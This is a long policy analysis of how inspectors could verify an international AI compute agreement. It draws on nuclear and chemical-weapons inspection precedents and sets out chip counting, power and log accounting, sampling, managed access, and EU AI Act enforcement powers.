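The threat of force got inspectors into buildings in Iraq, whereas the use of force against Iran was followed by the loss of almost all access. The cases also differed in other ways. The Security Council had specified what inspectors in Iraq were entitled to see, and Iraq's defeated government could hope to end the sanctions by cooperating. Iran had no comparable assurance that admitting inspectors would prevent another attack. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

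### What each treaty provides after a refusal

None of the treaties allows inspectors to enter by force. A state that refuses them entry may be in breach, but what happens next depends on other governments.

| Agreement | What can follow a refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards agreements | The Board can find that the Agency is unable to verify compliance, and report the state to the Security Council. The Agency can also cut off its technical aid | A permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions |
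| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Executive Council can ask the state to put matters right by a deadline. The conference of members can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the United Nations | Suspension mainly costs the state its vote and offices |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Much the same as under the chemical convention | Much the same |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any member can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate | A permanent member can veto the investigation |
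| INF Treaty and START I | The other side could raise the matter in the treaty's commission, or withdraw with six months' notice | Withdrawal ended the inspections as well |

The IAEA reported North Korea, Syria and Iran to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea in 1993 or on Syria in 2011. But it did sanction Iran from 2006, over an earlier stage of the nuclear dispute, and North Korea after its nuclear test that year.

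In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, the main penalty they could impose themselves. They did so because Syria had used chemical weapons and left its declarations incomplete, not because it had refused a challenge inspection. The suspension embarrassed Syria's government but did not make it give access to its records.

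Referring an AI case to the Security Council would be close to useless against the two most important suspects, the United States and China, because each can veto any penalty. An agreement between them would need consequences that each party could impose on the other by itself. The only serious one under the INF and START treaties was withdrawal. A smaller and quicker response, such as suspending the suspect's own right to inspect, would leave the rest of the agreement in force.

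### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

No challenge inspection took place in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to April 2022, and no request for one has come to light between then and December 2026. The treaty's inspectors carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in its first two decades. Syria is the best case for studying the lack of challenge inspections, because it joined the convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.

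On 7 April 2018, a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in the town of Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah, outside Damascus. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the three countries should have demanded an inspection instead. They were confident enough of their evidence to aim 76 missiles at Barzah, so they could have supplied its coordinates and a reason for suspicion in an inspection request.

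The threat of a challenge inspection failed to deter cheating in Syria, where researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war. No government demanded an inspection even in such a flagrant case, which gives other violators less reason to fear one. Supporters of the convention could say that nobody needed a challenge inspection because the threat of one deterred cheating. That may well be true of some governments, but there is no way to count violations that never happened.

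**An inconclusive result** is a more convincing worry. Suppose the accuser is 90% sure of a violation, and inspectors find proof at half of the sites where there is one. In 100 such cases, 90 suspects would be guilty, and inspectors would find proof against 45 of them. They would find nothing in the other 55 cases, but the suspect would be guilty in 45 of those, or 82%. The accuser could rationally remain suspicious, while the suspect would say publicly that the inspectors had cleared it.

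Something like this had already happened at Barzah. Inspectors went there twice in 2017 under a separate decision of the Executive Council, and the second visit found nothing improper. Greengarden notes that Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January and, citing security, delayed it until 25 February, which left ample time to move a few gas cylinders. The inspectors also did not see every area. After the missile strikes, scientists at the centre said it had been making medicines. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, warned more generally that an inspection in Syria that found nothing would help Russia discredit the inspectors.

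A government might keep quiet about a secret site it has just discovered to protect its intelligence, since a request for inspection has to identify the place and give supporting information. This explains Barzah less well, because the United States revealed its interest in the building by bombing it, and the Council had listed it for inspection in 2016. The source of some newer information might still have been worth protecting.

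**Fear of retaliation** is the hardest explanation to test because governments seldom admit to it. An accuser has to consider which of its own laboratories or chemical companies the accused might name in return. Syria had few ways to retaliate against the United States in this way, but its ally Russia had more. This fear could easily be the main obstacle between the United States and China, since each would have frontier AI laboratories to protect.

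A legal dispute also makes requesting a challenge inspection politically riskier. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state may request one only after it has exhausted consultation. Their reading seems weak given the text of Article IX, but an accused state could still use it to claim that the accuser broke the rules.

### The substitutes created for Syria

Governments also had **cheaper substitutes**. Instead of one formal accusation under Article IX, they set up several teams, each with a narrower task.

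The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, established in 2014, determines whether an attack with toxic chemicals took place. It visits sites when it can, collects samples and interviews witnesses, but its mandate does not include identifying who was responsible. Its team left for Syria five days after the Douma attack, but security risks kept it out of the town for almost a week after reaching the country. In March 2019 the mission concluded that the attack had involved a chemical containing reactive chlorine. Chlorine disperses quickly, whereas investigators have found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi village more than four years after an attack.

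The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to find out who was responsible. The Mechanism attributed several attacks to the Syrian government and others to the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed the extension of the Mechanism's mandate in November 2017, shortly after the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people.

The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In January 2023, almost five years after the Douma attack, its Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried it out. Syria had refused to deal with the team, so the team relied on samples, witnesses, satellite images and expert analysis.

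These teams produced findings without entering the places where Syria stored and made its weapons. A challenge inspection could have sent inspectors to a factory before the next attack. From 2014 onwards, a fourth group, the Declaration Assessment Team, came closer to such an inspection by questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration, but the OPCW never accepted it as complete while Assad was in power.

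Members held back over Syria mostly because they had substitutes for an inspection and feared that one would find nothing. These reasons explain less of their restraint before 2013, when they mostly raised their doubts in private. Concerns about retaliation and embarrassment probably mattered more then, although there is little evidence for any motive.

An AI verifier could not copy the most successful of these substitutes. Chemical attacks leave victims, witnesses and contaminated soil outside the suspected factory. A secret training run might harm nobody until much later, and most of the evidence would be inside the building. The Declaration Assessment Team is the better model because it started from discrepancies in a state's own paperwork, but it also shows how long a government can draw out such a discussion.

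### How far so few cases can be trusted

Of the IAEA's two special inspections, in Romania and North Korea, one succeeded. Even if the two countries had been chosen at random, that record would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. They were not a random sample, since Romania invited the inspectors and North Korea was a dictatorship that went on to build nuclear weapons. Governments that quietly gave in before anyone used a formal power hardly appear in the historical record, so the famous cases probably make compelled access look less effective than it is.

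Some conclusions need only a single example. North Korea, Iraq and Iran each show that inspectors can be kept out even when a state has a legal duty to admit them. Iraq also shows that an obstructive state may have less to hide than its accusers believe.

The cases also show suspects using delay to clean up or remove evidence, within hours at Fallujah and over months at Marivan. The inspectors at Fallujah still got their evidence because they saw the lorries leave. Delay should work in much the same way in a data centre, except that a trained model, unlike a uranium-enrichment magnet, can be removed without a lorry.

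A verifier that presses for more access can also lose the access it already has. North Korea announced its withdrawal a month after the Agency asked for access to two more sites, and Iran cancelled its inspection agreement on the day of a resolution critical of it. But about ten weeks after the Board's vote in June 2020, Iran agreed to open two locations, and inspectors had visited both by the end of September. If an AI verifier with meters on a state's declared clusters demanded to see one more building, the state might switch the meters off.

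Recording a refusal took from seven weeks for North Korea to three years for Syria. Syria's case took longest mainly because investigators kept making voluntary requests, which Syria could turn down without a clear breach. Evidence of a training run might not last even seven weeks. An agreement could set a date after which silence or further negotiation counts as a refusal, so that a government could not spend months disputing whether it had refused, as Iran did in 2020.

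## What inspectors could establish inside a data centre

With existing methods, inspectors inside a data centre could establish fairly well whether it holds unreported chips. They would find it much harder to tell whether those or any other chips had been used for an undeclared training run, because a chip looks the same whatever it has been computing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* tells inspectors to begin, where possible, with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable. The table lists the steps of an AI inspection roughly in that order, but inspectors should secure the logs first because someone could erase them during the count.

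| Step | What inspectors need | What they obtain | What it can prove | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Access to every room and an inventory with serial numbers | A total, and matches for a sample | Whether the hardware fits the declaration | Usable now |
| Check cabling and power | Wiring plans and access to electrical rooms | The site's maximum power and the speed of its links | What the cluster could do | Usable now |
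| Secure logs | Access to storage, and a duty not to delete | Sealed copies | That nobody altered the records afterwards | Software exists, but no agreed procedure |
| Interview staff | Private rooms, names and job titles | Accounts to compare with the records | Contradictions, or occasionally an admission | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
| Compare records with power and network data | Independent measurements for the same period | Chip-hours that no declared job explains | Whether an undeclared run was possible | Rough versions now, precise ones after more research |
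| Re-run samples of declared work | Code, data, saved models and a computer both sides trust | Matches or mismatches | Whether declared work happened as described | Prototypes |

### Counting and identifying chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials or accredited auditors could check on exported chips. The operator first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the inventory and take photographs. The paper rates on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but too costly for routine use.

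An export inspector checks whether the chips that should be in a building are there. At a suspected secret site, inspectors look for chips that nobody has declared, which is easier in one way. If the register lists no chips at an address and the inspectors find 10,000, they have proved a breach of the duty to declare without learning what the chips computed. But they must be sure they have seen every room. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of comparing a building with its design, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms.

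Someone can also fake a count with replica servers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that three men diverted American servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. The men allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that the indictment accuses a defendant of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

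One of the men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is a defendant and denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

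Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip identify itself with a secret key stored inside it. The second check takes longer, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key could impersonate the chip. A Chinese inspector might also not trust an American manufacturer's keys. In a cruder test that needs no keys, inspectors give the server a long computation whose answer they already know, and time it. A replica cannot do the computation, but someone could pass it to real chips elsewhere, so inspectors should first disconnect the server from the outside network.

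### Cabling and power

An operator training one model on thousands of chips normally connects the racks with very fast cables. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of these links at about 400 gigabytes per second and estimates that serving text to users needs only around 100 kilobytes per second for each rack. Inspectors who find the fast cables know that the cluster is suitable for large training runs. A cluster with only ordinary network connections probably is not, unless the operator uses one of the newer training methods that need much less bandwidth. The cables do not show which jobs used them, and someone could have replaced them before the visit.

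The electrical equipment sets an upper limit on the number of chips. A hall with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so if its transformers can supply 20, the inspectors should ask what the other 10 are for. The extra capacity may be innocent, since operators often install a duplicate supply in case the first fails. Baker and colleagues also recommend looking for hidden power cables and for backup generators that bypass the meters.

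Measurements taken during a visit could show something about what the chips are doing at the time. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expects power use, heat and network traffic to provide "some clues". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

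Even an error rate of 5% would produce many false alarms. If 15 of a site's 300 racks are doing forbidden training, the software will flag about 14 of them and about 14 of the other 285. If the operator stops the forbidden job before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors will have nothing to measure.

### Logs and staff

Inspectors depend heavily on logs to establish what happened before their visit. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic because they need this data for billing and catching fraud. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, normally also records who started each job and when. A company that uses its own chips may keep fewer records because it has no customers to bill.

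The H100 also has internal counters for operations and memory use. Engineers designed them for debugging, and low-level software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against someone determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters built into new chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting them into enough machines another 4 years.

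Logs written by the suspect prove little until inspectors compare them with something the suspect does not control, such as an employee's memory. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but are unsure how effective they would be because loyal staff can agree on a story. The most useful questions are probably those whose answers inspectors can check. For example, if an electrician remembers hall 3 running hot throughout March but the logs show it was idle, inspectors can investigate the contradiction.

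Inspectors should interview people separately and confirm that they are who they claim to be. Baker and colleagues propose testing whether a person knows what someone in that job should know, a check that might have exposed the false law-firm assistant. The host will worry that interviews reveal trade secrets, so both sides could agree on a narrow set of questions beforehand.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

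Compute accounting, the comparison of available chip-hours with declared work, can show whether there was room for an undeclared run. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves. Suppose 10,000 H100s were active for 90 days, and the operator declares one training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips were active for 21.6 million chip-hours in total. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would use about 14 million of these. The remaining 7.6 million would be enough for a second run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold.

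But the operator may reply that its software was inefficient, and that the declared run accounts for every chip-hour if utilisation was only 26%. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency, so that nobody can hide a job by claiming bad engineering. An honest company with inefficient software would then fail the check. They suggest that the verifier could help such a company improve its software, perhaps with compensation, although a government may not want to improve a rival's training.

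A second version starts from electricity. If P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, the total between times a and b is

total operations = ∫ₐᵇ P(t) · e(t) dt

P is easy to measure, but e is harder because it depends on the kind of arithmetic, how often the chips fetch data from memory, cooling and wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, for example, its chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. One meter per chip would give much better results than one for the whole building, but would require making and installing an enormous number of meters.

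The verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, which it would learn by running the same job on similar chips. Baker and colleagues say a cheat might be able to run the declared job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern, but that researchers still need to find out whether this is practical.

All three versions need reliable measurements from before the inspection. A declared site may have had meters for years. At a secret site, inspectors might have only the electricity company's records, which also include power used for cooling and lighting. These records could still show when the building became busy, and the suspect cannot easily delete them because another company holds them.

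Operators may also say that the chips were doing something other than AI. If the work is not sensitive, inspectors can test this directly by reading the code and checking the results. They can also consider whether the claim is plausible. As an example of an implausible claim, Baker and colleagues describe an AI company that says it spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

### Re-running samples of declared work

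During a long training run, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. To test a declaration, inspectors choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later one. If it does, that part of the run probably happened as described. Inspectors also learn how efficiently the code runs, which helps settle the argument about utilisation.

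The match will rarely be exact, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could remove these differences when re-running a finished model, rather than its training, by fixing the random choices, keeping the same requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that current prototypes for re-running a model's output leave about 1% of it unexplained. It recommends getting this below 0.01% before relying on re-running alone, since a developer could use the unexplained part to smuggle out secret work. It predicts that researchers could achieve this on short notice.

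An operator could invent a training run to account for the hours used by a secret one. Re-running randomly chosen parts of the claimed run should catch crude inventions, but researchers have shown that some fabricated records can pass simple versions of this test, so inspectors would also need to check the code and data.

The larger obstacle is finding a place to do the work that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". The host would hand over its most valuable code, and the inspectors could not rely on chips that the host might have altered. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the host controls the building around them and everything that leaves it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's hardware completely, but someone would have to build the facility before the first inspection.

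### How many checks are enough

A large site has too many racks for inspectors to examine each one thoroughly, so they would choose some at random. If a fraction f of the racks is illicit, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one illicit rack is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 5%, 59 checks give a 95% chance.

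| Share of racks that are illicit | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection at small sites, because inspectors do not check the same rack twice. If 15 of 300 racks are illicit, 54 checks are enough. A violator would do better to hide the same 15 racks among 3,000, where they make up 0.5% and the formula gives almost 600 checks.

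The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the racks, that the host cannot change a rack after learning it was chosen, and that the list includes every rack on the site. It also treats each rack as either illicit or not, but a violator could use all the racks illicitly for 5% of the time. Examining 59 racks on the wrong day would then reveal nothing, so inspectors would also have to sample days in the records.

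The formula's most important assumption is that inspectors recognise every illicit rack they check. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, 59 checks give them a 78% chance of finding at least one, and they need 119 checks to get back to 95%. If their chance of recognising each one is 10%, 59 checks give them a 26% chance.

In practice, the errors would often not be independent, because a violator would probably disguise every rack in the same way. Inspectors would then see through the disguise everywhere or nowhere. If they have a 50% chance of seeing through it, 59 checks give about a 48% chance of detection, and even a million checks would not raise that above 50%. Checking only the stickers on the replica servers would not expose the fraud, however many were checked, but switching on a few would expose it almost immediately. Better tests are therefore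 often more useful than more checks. Looking at racks cannot reveal an undeclared run, so inspectors would have to rely on the records and measurements.

Random sampling works better for re-running, because a fabricated segment should fail the comparison if the test is sound. In the earlier example, suppose the operator divides its declared run of 14 million chip-hours into 10,000 segments. Re-running 59 of them would take about 83,000 chip-hours, or about 83 hours on 1,000 trusted chips. That would just fit within the 84 hours that the chemical convention allows inside a site, if the inspectors did nothing else.

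The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 59 checks at an innocent site have a 45% chance of producing at least one. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray, and that the checks deter much less if a violator can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to find the common false alarms through testing and agree in advance how to investigate the rest.

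### Evidence that survives a delay

Computation leaves no residue like the uranium in Iran or the sarin in Iraq, which were still detectable years later. Specialists can sometimes recover deleted files, but an operator that encrypted a drive can make everything on it unreadable by destroying the key.

A trained model is even harder to pin down, because its owner can copy it before deleting it. A model of two terabytes takes less than three minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The inspectors would then find empty drives, and the violator would have lost nothing. The chemical convention's exit monitoring, which watches vehicles, would miss this. An AI agreement would need a separate set of duties that began when the host received notice:

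- The operator stops all deletion, including the automatic kind that clears old logs every few weeks.
- It computes a hash of the logs and other relevant files and sends it to the inspectors. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It does not reveal the contents, but inspectors can use it later to confirm that they have received the original.
- It records or limits the data that leaves the building.
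- Its guards, watched by the inspectors once they arrive, stop anyone from carrying out drives. This avoids having foreigners search the staff.

Inspectors would have to limit outgoing data for the whole building. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out the two-terabyte model would take almost eight months. But if that limit applied to each rack separately, 300 racks could send different pieces at the same time and finish in under a day. At a busy site, a building-wide limit would interrupt service to customers.

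Until the inspectors arrive, only the host's own staff can carry out these duties, so a violator could delete the incriminating logs and then send a valid hash of what was left. Cankaya proposes starting much earlier, with devices attached to the network cables at declared sites. These would continuously hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the traffic itself or a means of reproducing it. The verifier could later pick a random period and demand the data behind its hashes. An operator who had deleted that data could not produce a matching substitute. The failure would be on record, though nobody could tell what the missing data contained.

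Baker and colleagues calculate that storing data on how people use a model would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. Privacy is a bigger difficulty, since the data might include medical questions or government secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any data. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. That would limit leaks, but the data would be gone if a suspicion arose a month later. A compromise might be to keep a random sample for much longer, provided the operator cannot influence which items are in it.

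None of this would work at an undeclared cluster, because nobody has installed any devices there. Inspectors would have to rely on the chips, the staff, and records held by other companies, such as electricity and network bills. A government that suspects a secret cluster could ask for an order to preserve those records before it alerts the suspect.

### Managed access among computers

Managed access lets a host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors resolve the question they came to investigate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures that the host may take, several of which would cause problems in a data centre.

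| Measure in the chemical convention | Equivalent for AI compute | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Removing research plans and project lists | Plans for the undeclared run |
| Shrouding equipment | Covering racks and screens | The number and type of chips |
| Logging off computers | Closing the scheduler and monitoring displays | The jobs that are running |
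| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Letting a program examine the logs and report only yes or no | Little, if the logs are complete and the program works |
| Letting inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random | Letting them choose a share of the racks | A small cluster that the sample misses |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas | The same | Little in principle, but one person is easier to deceive |

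Inspectors in a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. If the host may log them off and cover them, the inspectors will learn only that it owns computers. These restrictions matter less in a chemical plant, where computers are usually incidental to the suspicion and an inspector can sample a reactor without them.

A limit on how many racks inspectors may select at random can be acceptable if they can still check a large enough share. If 15 of 300 racks are illicit and inspectors may select 30, they have about an 80% chance of including at least one illicit rack. If they may select only five, the chance falls to about 23%. Negotiators should therefore decide how small a hidden cluster they want to be able to find before they agree on a percentage.

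Under the chemical convention, a host that shields something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show that it is not part of a violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host also may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a violation. From the doorway of a server hall, an inspector could estimate the number of racks but could not tell what they had computed.

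Inspectors could sometimes rely on other evidence instead of going inside. If the host refuses to open a hall that does classified work, it could let them measure all the electricity that goes into the hall. A total that never exceeds half a megawatt would rule out 10,000 running H100s. But if the hall draws 10 megawatts and the host says that the chips are simulating nuclear weapons, inspectors would need a way to check that claim without seeing the classified work.

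The restriction on sample analysis may be the most useful precedent on the list. Chemical inspectors can agree to use equipment that reports only whether a listed chemical is present, so they do not learn a company's recipe. The equivalent in a data centre would be a program that both sides have inspected, which runs on the host's logs and reports only whether any job exceeded the limit.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

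Managed access is an attempt to solve a general problem in arms control. Daley takes the classic account of this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But the same access can reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspecting state needs no more access than the inspected state can tolerate. Coe and Vaynman argue that it often needs more, which would explain why arms control is so rare.

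The gap depends on the technology. Vaynman and another co-author, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a satellite can count them without seeing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who finds out which may also learn a company's secrets. Daley places AI compute between the two. A large cluster is conspicuous, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and weapons designers. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

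Better technology should let inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley argues that it can also make matters worse, because analysts with better AI can extract more secrets from the same data. The timing of a laboratory's jobs might reveal when it will release its next model, and chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A host must also consider what a rival could infer from stored data in five years' time, with systems that do not yet exist, so it offers less access. The verifier then becomes less certain, domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and the stricter checks frighten the host further.

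Better monitoring software can prevent an agreement if it makes the host tolerate fewer measurements than the verifier needs. Suppose a verifier needs 40 measurements a day from a site and the host will tolerate 50, so they can agree. New software then reduces what the verifier needs to 30, but the host, aware of what else the software could find, now tolerates only 20, so they can no longer agree. If the host's limit had fallen only to 35, they could still have agreed.

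Daley gives no evidence about which limit would fall faster for AI, and describes no case in which better monitoring caused an agreement to fail. The argument seems strongest for raw data such as minute-by-minute power readings, because analysts may always find new information in them. It is weaker for a program that reports only yes or no, because better software can learn little from a single answer. Many such answers about different jobs and dates could still together reveal what a laboratory is working on.

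#### Cryptographic replies

Cryptographers try to let the host prove that it complied without revealing anything else. In Cankaya's design, the host would load the data behind randomly selected hashes into a computer with no outside connection. The computer would check the data and release only an answer in an agreed format. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

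Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could eventually replace the isolated computer. Cankaya at first treated them as a backup, but later wrote in an update that this version was outdated because the proofs may be practical sooner than expected. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed zero-knowledge proofs, re-running and physical sensors at a meeting in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

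A proof covers only the data that goes into it. A host could truthfully prove that one network cable carried nothing forbidden while sending forbidden data over a second cable that no device monitors. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a precondition, with monitoring of everyone who enters and random inspections of the equipment. Cryptography might greatly reduce what inspectors need to see, but someone would still have to physically check for unmonitored cables.

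#### Institutional replies

Governments can also make spying harder through the rules of an inspection. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors the whole time. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use measuring devices with the same simple, published design, and that the host take some apart at random to look for hidden transmitters. Inspectors would read the results on site, under supervision, so that no data had to leave by network. States have sometimes accepted surprising openness when an agreement specified exactly what they had to share. Under START I, for example, the two sides exchanged almost all the data that their missiles transmitted in test flights, along with the equipment needed to interpret it.

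Daley proposes a standard called filterability, under which the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that they will ignore its secrets. A technical body would test what each method leaks before inspectors use it, including when someone repeats the same query many times or combines the answers with satellite images. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a state.

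Joint tests could begin before governments agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The first could use a rented cluster, with one team hiding a training run among ordinary jobs and another trying to find it from logs and meter readings. After enough repetitions, the teams would know how often inspectors recognise a disguised run and how often they accuse an innocent operator.

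## Compelling access to a company under domestic law

Most of the chips an inspector might want to count belong to private companies, and a government has much more power over a company on its own territory than over another state. A state owes inspectors access only if it has consented to a treaty, and if it later refuses, other governments can impose political consequences but can't send the police. A company has to obey domestic law whether or not it agreed to it. If it turns inspectors away, officials can ask a judge for an order, the judge can fine the company or jail managers who disobey, and police can enter by force. Iran made inspectors wait seven months for one visit and eight for another, which a company could hardly do once a court had ordered it to grant access.

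Companies also have rights against the state. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), after French officials searched construction companies' offices without a judge's permission. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a government that reveals them may owe compensation. A company can also appeal, which takes time.

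Domestic law can help find an undeclared computing cluster only if the government wants to find it. A government that runs or tolerates a secret cluster won't send its own inspectors there. Foreign inspectors would need a treaty, usually with a domestic statute to implement it.

### The European Union's ladder

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission has them, so a national regulator with suspicions can only ask the Commission to act.

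| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | The developer tells the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office about a model that may be dangerous or that meets the conditions for notification |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91–93) | The AI Office may talk to the developer before using any of the next three powers |
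| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission demands documents and other information it needs to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts appointed by the Commission, test the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission tells the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

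*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, allows an evaluation to check compliance only if the information already gathered is insufficient, but an investigation of systemic risk can begin with an evaluation. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. A request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. The Commission chooses the deadline, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention fixes it at ten days for a clarification request.

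These powers suit a model that the Commission already knows about. The Commission can ask for the source code or for access through an API, which lets outside programs send the model questions. Testers could learn a good deal about what the model can do, but not how many operations went into training it. An information request under Article 91 would help more, because the documentation that developers must keep includes the computing resources and time used for training. If the developer gave a false figure, though, the Commission would have trouble proving it was false without seeing the data centre.

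Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter premises, but other EU laws do. In competition cases, the Commission's inspectors can arrive at a company's offices unannounced, copy records and seal rooms. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, they can also demand explanations of a company's computer systems and algorithms. The Commission can fine companies for interfering with an inspection. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on the door of a room where they had left documents overnight. National authorities can also make unannounced visits to check products, including some AI systems, but lawmakers designed that power for goods on the market, not for training runs.

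A secret model might also fall outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the text with the changes made in July, shows that the act still excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The European Commission nevertheless tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The two rules are consistent if the company intends to sell the model. But a company that trains a model only for its own research could argue that it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

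The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal evaluation of a general-purpose model, so nobody yet knows how a large developer would respond to either.

#### What a fine of 3% can deter

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it put its chance of being caught at 20%, its expected fine would be at most €120 million. It might well accept that cost to release the leading model a few months early.

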